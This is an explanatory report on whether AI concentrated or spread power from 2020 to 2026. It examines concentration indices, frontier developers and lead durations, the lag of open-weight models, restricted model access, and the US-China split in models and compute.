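# AI concentration and diffusion, 2020 to 2026: what the evidence shows

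## What would count as AI concentrating or spreading power, and how is it measured?

Since about 2020, a small number of companies have built artificial intelligence (AI) models that hundreds of millions of people use to write, program, translate and get answers to questions. Economists, technologists and officials disagree about whether AI on balance concentrates power or spreads it. The centralization camp thinks it concentrates power in the companies that can afford to build the best models, in the one or two countries where those companies are based, or in governments that can use AI to monitor and police their people. The diffusion camp thinks it spreads power because prices fall, rivals catch up, and someone with a phone can now get help that used to mean paying a professional.

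Concentration means that a small number of companies, countries or people hold most of something. Diffusion means that AI capability or use reaches more people, firms and countries. Neither definition specifies what to measure, so the same industry can show both. For example, five chatbot companies may compete fiercely while all five run on one supplier's chips, which is diffusion in chatbots and concentration in chips. Much of the disagreement over whether AI is concentrating or spreading power is therefore about which figures matter, since both sides can cite accurate ones.

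### The layers of AI production

AI production has five layers, each with its own sellers and buyers. The first is chip equipment, the machines that chip factories need. The most important are the scanners that print the finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The second is chips. Nvidia and a few others design accelerators, processors suited to the arithmetic of AI, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them and joins them to fast memory. The third is data centres and the cloud, where companies install accelerators by the thousand and rent out time on them. The largest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers, and newer firms that mainly rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, are called neoclouds. Both sell compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train and run models.

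In the model layer, developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic turn compute and data into general-purpose models. A frontier model performs at or near the best level available at its date. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and, with the right hardware, run. The last layer is applications, such as ChatGPT, a programmer's coding assistant or a bank's help desk. One company can occupy several layers, as Google does with its own chips, cloud, models and apps.

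Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, divides the supply chain differently, splitting chipmaking into design software, memory, packaging, lithography and fabrication, and adding electricity and minerals beneath it. Akimitsu's concentration scores range from about 1,150 for the use of frontier models to the maximum of 10,000, which indicates a monopoly, for extreme-ultraviolet scanners.

The layers need to be treated separately because control of one can give power over the next. The only supplier of an input may raise its price or refuse to sell it, and the input's share of the buyer's costs determines which threat matters more. If an input makes up a fraction θ of a product's cost, a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises that cost by θ percent. For a metal that accounts for 0.1 percent of the cost of a chip, a tenfold price rise would make the chip only 0.9 percent more expensive,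 but an embargo would stop production. Akimitsu uses gallium as an example. China produces about 99 percent of the primary metal, put it under export licensing in 2023 and banned its sale to the United States in 2024. Ranking the layers by revenue would miss this kind of power, because it would have put gallium near the bottom.

### Putting a number on concentration

The simplest measure is the three-firm share, which is the combined market share of the three largest firms. The usual alternative is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page defines as the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. The HHI approaches zero when many small firms divide a market and reaches 10,000 when one firm has all of it. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of firms, which is how many equal-sized firms would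 produce the same HHI.

An invented market with four sellers shows how the measures behave.

| Firm | Country | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | 50 | 2,500 |
| B | X | 25 | 625 |
| C | Y | 15 | 225 |
| D | Y | 10 | 100 |
| Total | | 100 | 3,450 |

The three-firm share is 90 percent, the HHI is 3,450 and the effective number of firms is about 2.9. A market with shares of 30, 30, 30 and 10 percent has the same three-firm share, but its HHI is only 2,800, equivalent to about 3.6 equal firms. An older version of the US merger guidelines, in its section on *Concentration and Market Shares*, used the HHI rather than a top-four share because the HHI reflects both how the top four firms divide their part of the market and the makeup of the rest of the market.

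Grouping the same four firms by country gives country X 75 percent and country Y 25, so the index rises to 5,625 plus 625, or 6,250, and the effective number drops to 1.6. Customers still choose among the same four sellers at the same prices. The index rises because combining two shares *a* and *b* always adds 2*ab* (here 2,500 for A and B, and 300 for C and D), so a coarser grouping can never lower it. The index by firm is the relevant one for a buyer worried about prices, while a government worried that a foreign state might cut off supply needs the index by country. The gap can be wider in real data. Akimitsu puts the developers of frontier models near 500 by firm and above 5,000 by country. The country figure needs care, because the index cannot fall below 5,000 when only two countries produce something, even if their shares are equal.

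The labels for these numbers come from American merger control. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in their 2010 guidelines that a market was highly concentrated above 2,500. *Guideline 1* of the 2023 guidelines lowered the threshold to 1,800, where it had also been from 1982 until 2010. A market of five equal firms, which has an index of 2,000, would therefore have been highly concentrated in 2009, moderately concentrated in 2011 and highly concentrated again in 2024, with no change in market shares. Andrew Ferguson, as chairman of the FTC, announced in 2025 that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect after the change of administration.

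The threshold is also narrower than its use in AI debates suggests, because it applies only to mergers. Under the 2023 text, officials presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the market above 1,800 or creates a firm with a share over 30 percent. The merging firms may rebut the presumption. A company that reaches a 60 percent share by winning customers does not trigger it.

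Analysts must decide whose shares to count before squaring them, and this decision introduces more error than the arithmetic. Sources often group small sellers as "other". Akimitsu includes that group in the market total but does not square its share, so the result is a lower bound. In the invented market, hiding firm D inside "other" would lower the index only from 3,450 to 3,350, but an "other" share of 40 percent would leave a great deal unknown. Ownership can also change the result. If firm A held a controlling stake in firm C, an analyst could reasonably count them as one firm and report 4,950 for the same market.

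Liu, Ji and Lin (2026) show how much such choices can matter in *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts*, a study of who holds UNI, a cryptocurrency token whose transfers are all public. They varied which holders counted, which types of address they excluded, the period over which they added up flows, and whether they treated several addresses with one owner as one holder. Across these defensible choices, the HHI ranged from 109 to 2,336, while the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality, varied by less than 0.003. The two statistics measure different things. Two firms with half a market each have a Gini of zero, because their shares are equal, but an HHI of 5,000. Records of AI use are far less complete than a public ledger, so a single HHI for "the AI market" is less reliable than a four-digit figure makes it look.

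### Five things to count

*Compute* is a measure of the power to build and run models, and to decide who else may. Akimitsu cites Girish Sastry and colleagues (2024), who argue that governments can govern compute because it is physical, so they can detect it, count it and deny it to someone. But companies do not publish inventories of their chips, so analysts estimate holdings from chip sales, company accounts and the size of data centres. Akimitsu instead uses each cloud company's share of revenue, reported by the market researcher Synergy Research Group, and marks the figure as a "proxy", the weakest of four confidence grades. Even a perfect count of who owns the chips would not show who can use them, since a neocloud may have promised all its capacity to one developer for years. Nor would it account for better algorithms, which let a developer do more with the same hardware, so a small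 holder of compute can sometimes keep pace with a large one.

*Revenue* reflects a firm's power to charge customers and to finance future work. In its 2010 guidelines, the Department of Justice treated revenue as normally the best measure of a firm's position, because a firm earns it only by overcoming every real obstacle to a sale. The department also noted the exception that matters most for AI, which is that a much cheaper product can take large sales from established ones while earning little itself. An open-weight model that a company downloads and runs on its own machines may earn its developer nothing, and it would then be missing from a revenue table however many people rely on it.

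Revenue figures for AI also vary in quality. Listed companies publish audited accounts, market researchers sell estimates, and much of what the public knows about private developers comes from press reports of a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. If a company earns $10 million in January and $10 million more each month than the month before, it earns $120 million in December. Its run rate is then $1.44 billion, but its booked revenue for the year is $780 million. Comparing that run rate with a slower-growing rival's booked revenue would overstate the faster company's relative size by almost a factor of two. Adding up revenue across the layers of the industry can also count the same money several times, because one customer's dollar can appear in the accounts of an app, a model developer, a cloud company and a chip designer.

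*Usage* is a closer measure of influence over what people read, ask and learn to depend on. The data come from several sources that seldom agree. Statistical offices and pollsters ask people and firms whether they use AI, traffic trackers estimate website visits, and companies choose when to announce user numbers. Akimitsu uses data from OpenRouter, a platform through which software developers send requests to many companies' models, and warns that it is only one platform, not a census. Use on OpenRouter is probably less concentrated than AI use as a whole, because developers who go there like to switch among models, while people who use a single chatbot app don't appear in its data. Most usage counts also mix up adoption (whether a person or firm uses AI at all) with intensity (how much and for what), so someone who asks for a recipe once a month and an engineer who runs coding agents all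 day each count as one user.

Another measure is the *capability lead*, which is how far ahead the best developer is and for how long. It tracks the power to do something that nobody else can yet do. Analysts can express the lead in points on a test or in the months before a rival matches the score. Months are usually easier to compare across tests, since a five-point gap may be trivial on one test and enormous on another. Developers publish their own scores, and outside testers rerun some of the tests. Scores leave out models that a company uses internally but has not released, and they overstate the ability of models whose training data contained the test questions.

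A count of models is a poor measure of how far ahead the leading developers are. The developer-level index near 500 that Akimitsu takes from the research institute Epoch AI corresponds to about twenty organisations with equal shares of the models. Because each model counts the same, the index is evidence that many organisations release large models, but not that twenty of them are equally good.

*Political influence* is the hardest of the five to measure, partly because there is no obvious total to divide into shares. In the United States, lobbyists report their spending to Congress and political committees report donations to the Federal Election Commission, and researchers add these up. These records miss informal influence, such as when officials take technical advice from the companies they oversee, staff move between government and those companies, or a ministry cannot easily replace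 a supplier. They also leave out the power that governments gain. Measuring that would require looking at state capacity, meaning a government's ability to tax, deliver services, monitor, police and fight.

In theory, this measure should follow the others. The economist Luigi Zingales, whose work Akimitsu draws on, argued in 2017 that a firm that dominates its market can better afford to influence politics and has more to gain from doing so, and that economic and political power then reinforce each other. But the measure need not follow closely. On the token ledger that Liu and colleagues studied, many addresses handled the traffic, but two holders together had enough votes to reach the quorum for changing the rules, and most of the holders able to propose changes were not the ones handling the traffic. A token is very different from a legislature, but this case shows that wide participation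 can coexist with narrow control over the rules.

### Why concentration is not market power

Market power is the ability to keep prices above cost, or quality below what competition would force, without losing too many customers. Specialists have warned for decades against inferring it directly from a concentration index such as the HHI. Berry, Gaynor and Scott Morton (2019), in *Do Increasing Markups Matter?*, point out that concentration can rise because one firm finds a cheaper way to produce and grows, because two firms merge and raise prices, or because customers become better at comparing products and switch to the best one. Customers lose in the second case and gain in the third. In AI, a developer with a very large share may have bought its rival or may have the better model.

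Even in the Cournot model, the textbook case where the HHI does bear on prices, the HHI alone does not determine market power. In this model, firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. The average gap between price and marginal cost, as a fraction of the price, equals the HHI (on a scale from 0 to 1) divided by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage of sales that the whole market loses when prices rise by 1 percent. The invented market has an HHI of 0.345, so the average margin is 34.5 percent of the price if the elasticity is 1 and 11.5 percent if it is 3. Berry and colleagues add that the Cournot model does not describe most industries well.

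Akimitsu cites Shapiro's *Protecting Competition in the American Economy* (2019) for the points that a broad national concentration figure may not match any market in which buyers actually choose, and that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers. Shapiro still called for stricter merger control and more vigilance against dominant firms, including large technology companies, that shut rivals out.

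Whether a high concentration index reflects real market power depends largely on four facts about the market, each of which can make that power look greater or smaller than it is.

An analyst has to draw the market's boundary first, because every share depends on it. Suppose that, in the invented market, firm A sells only to consumers, the other three sell only to businesses, and neither group of buyers can use the other's products. The consumer market is then a monopoly with an HHI of 10,000, the business market has an HHI of 3,800, and the combined figure of 3,450 is lower than both. A boundary can also be too narrow, for instance if an analyst counts only paid models when many customers could make do with a free open-weight one. The Department of Justice guidelines of 2010 offered a test, which is whether a single seller of everything inside the boundary could profitably impose a small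 but lasting price rise. If so many buyers would switch to something outside that the rise would be unprofitable, the boundary is too narrow. Akimitsu argues that the boundary is already settled for the scanners, advanced packaging and gallium, since a chipmaker has no ready substitute. That is persuasive for those steps but much less so for models, where a law firm's alternatives differ from a teenager's.

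Ease of switching also affects how well market share measures a firm's strength. Where customers sign long contracts or find it hard to leave, the 2010 guidelines suggested looking at revenue from recently won customers instead of all customers. Total share may overstate the current strength of a firm that serves half the market but wins only a tenth of this year's new business, and understate that of a small firm that wins most new contracts.

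Many AI customers use several suppliers at once, which economists call multi-homing. Suppose 100 firms each use model A, model B or both. If 80 use A and 60 use B, then 40 use both. An analyst who rescales these counts to add up to 100 percent gets shares of 57 and 43 and an HHI of about 5,100, the same as if 57 firms used only A and 43 used only B. But if one supplier raises its price, the 40 shared customers can move their work to the other the same day, without having to switch to a new supplier. A developer with many such customers therefore has less power than its share implies.

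Finally, some leads last longer than others. Suppose three firms hold 70, 20 and 10 percent of a market and trade places every year, so that each leads once in three years. The HHI is 5,400 in each year but about 3,300 for the three years combined, because each firm has a third of the total sales. The Department of Justice wrote in 2010 that even a highly concentrated market can be very competitive if shares swing over short periods as rivals improve their offers, and it gave concentration more weight where shares had been stable. Turnover doesn't rule out harm, though. A brief lead is harmless if rivals can undo what the leader did with it, but less so if the leader used those months to sign ten-year contracts or buy up scarce chips.

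### Having more AI and having most of it

All of the measures so far are relative, describing how much each actor has compared with others. Other measures describe absolute spread, such as the number of people who use AI or the skills that the cheapest model offers. The HHI doesn't measure absolute spread, because if every firm in a market sells ten times as much as before, the shares and the index stay the same. Conversely, a survey that finds twice as many users doesn't show whether one company serves them all.

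Concentration and diffusion can therefore rise together. Suppose a university owns 100 accelerators and the largest company owns 10,000. A few years later, the university has 1,000 and the company has a million. The university can run ten times as much computation as before, but its share of the pair's total has fallen from about 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. Both the diffusion camp and the centralization camp can cite this example as evidence.

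Whether people's absolute gains from AI matter more than the gaps between them depends on what they use it for. Someone who wants a medical letter explained gets the full benefit even if a corporation has a million times more computing power. In contests where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as a bidding war for engineers, a lawsuit, an election campaign or an attack on a computer network, a tenfold improvement can leave a person worse off if the opponent improved a hundredfold. Many cases mix the two. A small shop that adopts AI bookkeeping saves money but may still lose ground to a chain that used AI to redesign its whole supply system. In that case, adoption rises among shops of every size while the gap between them widens.

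## How many companies can build a leading model, and how long does a lead last?

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level at the top of Epoch AI's index of model capability. Two more companies were about half a year behind them, and at least nine were within a year. GPT-3 had no close competitor when OpenAI released it in 2020. More companies can now build a model near the best, but the number depends on how small a gap counts as near. The best models also cost far more to train than they did in 2020, and their developers keep more about them secret.

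### Who joined and who left

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), about ten times as many as any comparable earlier model. The companies that trained larger models over the next two years already had huge computing budgets. Microsoft and Nvidia together trained a model with 530 billion parameters in 2021, Baidu trained one with 260 billion in China, and Google trained one with 540 billion in 2022.

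GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, reopened the gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* tracks the gap with scores from Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. In early 2023 OpenAI's best model scored 1,322 and Google's 1,117. Arena scores work much like chess ratings, and by the usual chess formula, a 205-point gap means voters prefer the stronger model about three times in four.

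Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, was the first to pass GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, with Claude 3 Opus in early 2024. Open-weight developers took longer. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of results on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, found that more than a year passed before Meta's Llama 3 405B matched GPT-4. They caught up faster on "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI introduced o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek released the first capable open-weight equivalent, R1, four months later.

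Several other entrants got close to the frontier within two or three years. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by July 2025 its Grok 4 scored 147.1 in Epoch AI's table, the same as OpenAI's o3 from that April. DeepSeek and Moonshot, Chinese companies that also began in 2023, release their main models with open weights, as does Z.ai, an older spin-off from Tsinghua University. Z.ai's GLM-4.6 scored 141 in September 2025, nine points behind GPT-5. By June 2026 its GLM-5.2 had reached almost 153, but it was still nearly nine points behind the leader. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), which reports a different index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, lists the best model in June from the phone maker Xiaomi, a later entrant, at 53.8, a little ahead of the best from xAI and DeepSeek.

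Most companies that stopped trying to build leading models did so when a richer firm hired away their people. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two founders of Inflection AI and most of its staff, and Inflection stopped competing to build the strongest models. Amazon hired the founders of Adept that June, and Google hired the founders of Character.AI in August. In each case the larger company paid for a licence and hired people without buying the firm, so a list of acquisitions would omit all three.

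Meta also seemed to be dropping out of the leading group until April 2026. Its Llama 3.1 405B had helped bring open-weight models within 7 Arena points of the best closed model in August 2024, but Meta's Arena score stayed flat from early 2025, and by March 2026 it was 168 points behind the leader. In April, Meta released Muse Spark, which placed it fourth among developers in Epoch AI's June table. Customers could use Muse Spark through Meta's servers but could not download it.

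New companies are still releasing models, but not leading ones. In November 2026 Thinking Machines, the start-up of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, released a small open-weight model that scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis (2026) index. The leaders had scored 53 on the September version of the index.

### Three ways to count

Counting *notable models* gives the longest list. Stanford HAI uses Epoch AI's hand-compiled list of models that advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or drew many citations. In 2025 OpenAI had 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11, Anthropic 7 and xAI 5, and twenty organisations had at least one. The top three accounted for 42 of about 95 models, or 44 percent. But the counts reflect research interest and frequent releases as well as model strength. LG has as many entries as DeepSeek, and the University of Illinois has as many as Meta, although the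 university is unlikely to train a rival to GPT-5. Xiaomi doesn't appear at all, and Stanford HAI cautions that the list is not a census.

A *training-compute threshold* looks more objective. Analysts estimate how many arithmetic operations each developer used to train a model, then count the developers above some line. A common line is 10²⁵, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. In Epoch AI's table, the developers above it include OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Alibaba. Lowering the line to 4 × 10²⁴ adds DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Raising it to 10²⁶ removes GPT-5, estimated at 6.6 × 10²⁵, but keeps Grok 4, which used perhaps eight times as much compute and scored lower.

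A worse problem with this rule is that Google fails it for lack of data. The compute column is blank for Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and nearly every American model of 2026. Where figures exist, they may rest on guesses. Epoch AI knew only that Z.ai had trained GLM-4 on ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text), so it used someone else's speculation that the model had 200 billion parameters. The standard rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, then gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the guess had been 150 billion, the result would have been 9 × 10²⁴ and Z.ai would have fallen below the threshold.

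The most direct way to count these companies is by how far their best models are from the top score. Epoch AI's index combines results from many standard tests, called benchmarks, and gives harder ones more weight. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. The table shows the best model from each of nine developers in Epoch AI's June 2026 data. The last column converts the gap in points into months at 14 points a year, the rate at which Epoch AI found that the top score had risen since September 2024.

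| Developer | Best model by June 2026 | Score | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.3 | under 1 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 9.9 | 8.5 |
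| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 11.6 | 9.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 12.4 | 10.6 |

Two developers are within three months of the leader, four within six months, seven within nine and all nine within a year. Including Xiaomi, MiniMax and ByteDance would probably raise the counts for the longer periods. The data give no reason to prefer one of these cut-offs. A company choosing a supplier for routine office work might be happy with any of the nine, while one that wants the best available model for programming has two to choose from.

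The conversion to months also assumes that the frontier keeps improving at its old rate. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models had improved by about 29 points a year since October 2025, compared with 15 before, according to Globaia's *The Acceleration*. That publication is a set of charts that draws partly on Epoch AI's data. If the whole frontier improved as fast as METR's estimate for Anthropic, xAI would be five months behind and all nine companies would be within six months.

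Other indices rank the companies differently. On Arena in March 2026, Stanford HAI found Anthropic first at 1,503, followed by xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481. At those scores, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's only about 53 percent of the time, so the lead was small. xAI ranked second on Arena but last of nine in Epoch AI's table three months later. Part of the difference may arise because developers can tune models to suit Arena's voters, as research cited by Stanford HAI suggests.

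In a newer Artificial Analysis ranking from September, reproduced in the newsletter The Code, Anthropic and OpenAI tied at 53, Meta had 48, Z.ai and Moonshot 44, Alibaba 40 and DeepSeek 36. In January, its index had Google two points behind OpenAI and one behind Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. OpenAI and Anthropic are at or near the top of all these rankings, and the next several places depend heavily on the test and the month.

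### How long a lead lasts

GPT-4 held first place on Epoch AI's index for about a year. Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI found in July 2026 that the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (The Decoder) reports from the same analysis that the lead changed hands 17 times after Claude 3 Opus took it in February 2024. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

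Those seven weeks are how long a model holds the record, and companies often replace their own models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record from o1 on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI took it back with o3 sixteen days later. OpenAI then beat o3 with o3-pro, so the record passed to a new model but stayed with the same company. Globaia finds 12 changes of company between March 2023 and November 2026. None came in GPT-4's first year, so the record changed companies about every twelve weeks on average over the other 33 months or so.

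Some of these changes are also too small for the index to detect reliably. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Epoch AI announced that it had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160, according to ProPakistani. Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever it adds models or tests, and in a later version of the table GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3. The uncertainty range for each model is about 11 points wide, so strictly this counts as a tie. If other changes of lead were as narrow, there were fewer than 17 changes and the typical lead lasted longer than seven weeks.

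Still, these figures don't appear to show one company pulling ahead. Artificial Analysis judged at the end of 2025 that the race had not consolidated during the year and that competition had intensified. But the record-holders named above all belong to three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so competition for the record is less open than the count of 17 changes suggests.

Leads may also be getting larger. Globaia gives Claude Fable 5.2 a top score of 174 in November 2026, 13 points above the June record. That gain took about five months, but would have taken eleven at the earlier pace. Whether the lead lasts depends on how quickly OpenAI, Google and others match it.

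### How far behind the open-weight models are

A company that cannot train a leading model can still run an open-weight one, so the delay between the best closed model and the best open-weight model matters to many more firms than the race for first place. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one on its index by an average of three months, or about 7 points. It repeated the comparison in May 2026 for the period since January and found a lag of four months and 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

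A difference of one month is small next to the uncertainty in the scores. However, the gap has also widened on Arena since August 2024. According to Stanford HAI, the best closed model led the best open one by 174 points in May 2023, 7 in August 2024 and 49 in March 2026. The lag is longer on a few specialised tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

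A single model's measured lag can double depending on the index used. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from the release of the first closed model to score at least as high on Artificial Analysis's index. That was GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months before GLM-5.2. The same method applied to Epoch AI's table gives Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, and a lag of about seven months. Neither figure includes GLM-5.2's distance from the leading model, which was 9 points ahead on the Artificial Analysis index when GLM-5.2 came out.

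Public figures may understate how far open models lag. Epoch AI notes evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively, which would make the gap look smaller. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and estimated that the public tests understate the gap by almost half. It also warned that private tests may overstate the gap, since testers may use outside hosting companies that run open models badly. Six months is probably a safer working estimate of the gap than four, though the evidence for it is thin.

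The newer open models seem to do useful work despite their lag. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that hardly anyone used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in 2025, but that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's revenue growth. This is a trade newsletter's judgement, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the scores.

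Downloads give a rough idea of whose open models people choose. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, obtained the full download history of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total, which left 851,000 models and 97.6 percent of all downloads. They counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation, because software that nobody has updated keeps downloading old models automatically. When calculating shares over time, they credited downloads of an adapted model to the developer of the original.

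By this measure, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40 and 60 percent of downloads before late 2022. Their share then fell steeply, while developers outside the top twenty went from about 20 percent of downloads to more than half. In the last year of the data, DeepSeek had 9.6 percent and Alibaba's Qwen had 4.6 percent, and Longpre and colleagues think downloads could become concentrated again around these two.

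The fall is weaker evidence about the frontier than it seems. Most early downloads were of small models that classify text or help with search, which Google and others had given away, and many later ones were of image generators that hobbyists had adapted. Much of the gain therefore went to people who build on other developers' models. The table for the last year credits each upload to whoever posted it, and the largest share, 16.4 percent, belongs to a community that repackages models to run on ordinary computers. Downloads also do not measure use, because a company can download a model once and serve it to a million customers.

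### Cost, secrecy and restricted access

Companies still compete to build the leading models, although the cost of training one has risen steeply. Globaia estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has grown more than 10,000-fold since 2020. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, and Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training Grok 4 took about 24 times as much compute. The cost has risen less than 24-fold because chips do more arithmetic per dollar than they did in 2023, but few organisations can afford it.

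Matching an older model has meanwhile become much cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, and V4-Pro scored about 24 points higher. This is how the list of nine developers could grow while the cost of building the best model rose beyond what most of them could afford. The estimates cover only the training of the finished model, not failed runs, experiments or salaries, so they understate what a newcomer would have to spend.

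Universities now produce almost no notable AI models on their own. Stanford HAI attributes 87 of the notable models of 2025, or 91.6 percent, to industry, one to academia alone, and five to joint projects. Stanford and Tsinghua have each produced 26 since 2014. Academic groups still publish a great deal of AI research, but they seldom train the large models they study.

Companies also disclose less about how they train. Developers released no training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and released open-source code for only four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the parameter count, training data size and training duration of their most expensive models. Open-weight developers have become more secretive too. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79 percent in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025.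 When the training data is not available, a rival can still study and adapt an open-weight model but cannot easily learn how to make the next one.

In 2026 a further barrier appeared: the public may not get the strongest version of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use and will not perform certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic had given an earlier model, Mythos Preview, only to selected partners through Project Glasswing.

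Concern about dangerous uses can justify restricting a model to chosen organisations, but this gives them abilities that their competitors cannot buy. Restricted access also makes the leader's advantage harder to measure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent evaluators could not test Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, the safeguards sent about 8 percent of the tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Some evaluators accepted the older model's answers and others counted a refusal as a failure, so the same model could get two different scores. Rivals and regulators cannot tell from either score how far ahead Anthropic's best system was for the people allowed to use it.

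## Which countries build the models and host the computing power?

Of the nine developers within a year of the best model in June 2026, five are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek). The best Chinese model was about seven months behind the best American one. The hardware gap is much larger. By the newest estimate, the United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022.

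### Counting models by country

Stanford HAI credits the United States with 50 of the notable models of 2025, China with 30 and South Korea with five. LG made four of South Korea's five. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. A model counts for a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there, so a joint project can count for more than one country.

Counts of notable models for a given year can change long after it ends, so figures from different editions of Stanford HAI's annual report don't form a time series. The 2025 edition counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese institutions and three from European ones. The 2026 edition reports that releases fell in every major region between 2024 and 2025, yet China's 2025 count is about twice the 15 first reported for 2024. The two editions are consistent only if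 Epoch AI, which maintains the list, later added enough 2024 models to put China above 30 and the United States above 50. On the list as it stood in February 2026, the world total rose from 50 notable models in 2020 to 119 in 2023, then fell to 95 in 2025.

Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), the web page for the same chapter, gives 59 American and 35 Chinese models for 2025. It does not explain why these counts differ from the chapter's, but it may use another version of Epoch AI's list. The American share of the two countries' total is about 63 percent with either set of counts.

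A broader sample puts China ahead of the United States. Akimitsu, also using Epoch AI data, counts 164 models for 2025, of which 79 are Chinese and 68 American. Akimitsu calls them all frontier models, but 164 models cannot all have been near the best of their year, and many did not stand out enough for the notable list. So Chinese organisations probably release more large models, while more of the American ones attract attention. Chinese models also accounted for about two-thirds of use on the developer platform OpenRouter in July 2026.

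Akimitsu's index of concentration by country rose from about 2,977 in 2023, equivalent to 3.4 countries with equal shares, to about 5,539 in 2026, equivalent to 1.8. The 2025 shares imply a value between 4,000 and 4,200. The rise up to 2025 is based on more than a hundred models a year, but the 2026 figure is based on only 23, released by July. If three countries had released 16, 6 and 1 of these, the index would be 5,539, and moving one model from the first country to the second would lower it to about 5,200. The 2026 figure is therefore too uncertain to show that concentration kept rising after 2025.

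Weighting models by the compute used to train them keeps minor releases from distorting the comparison between countries. Poleg, on the website *Old/New*, adds up Epoch AI's estimates of that compute and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. The split between the two is less reliable. Most of the leading American models of 2026 have no compute estimate and are left out of the total, so the American share is probably too low.

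### How far behind the Chinese models are

Press reports in 2026, such as The Next Web (2026), often used the wrong starting date and two different measures to describe how the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed. They reported a fall from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023 to 2.7 percent in March 2026.

The larger figures come from Stanford HAI (2025) and describe the end of 2023. They are the gaps between the best American and Chinese models in the percentage of questions answered correctly on four standard tests. The smallest gap was 13.5 points.

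| Test | Subject | Gap, end of 2023 (points) | Gap, end of 2024 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| MMMU | Questions that include images | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 31.6 | 3.7 |

Chinese models improved a great deal in 2024, but the tests may exaggerate how fully they caught up, because a test can no longer show differences between the best models once they answer nearly every question correctly.

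The 2.7 percent is a difference in Arena ratings. In March 2026, Stanford HAI had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview at 1,464. The 39-point gap is 2.7 percent of the lower score, but the percentage means little because Arena's zero is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every rating, voters would prefer each model as often as before, but the gap would become 8.4 percent.

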